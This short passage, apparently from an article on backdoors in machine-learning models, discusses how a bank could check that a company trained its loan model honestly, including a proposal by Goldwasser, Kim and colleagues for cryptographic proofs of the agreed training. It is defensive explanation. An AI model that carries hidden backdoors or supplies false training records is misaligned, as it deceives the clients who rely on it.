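Even if ARC succeeds, its method will help only people who can observe the training. The bank in the loan example can't, and a dishonest company could give it a false record. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training method on the agreed data. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training. The bank would also have to specify the training method, and if it knew enough to do that, it might only need to rent computers.
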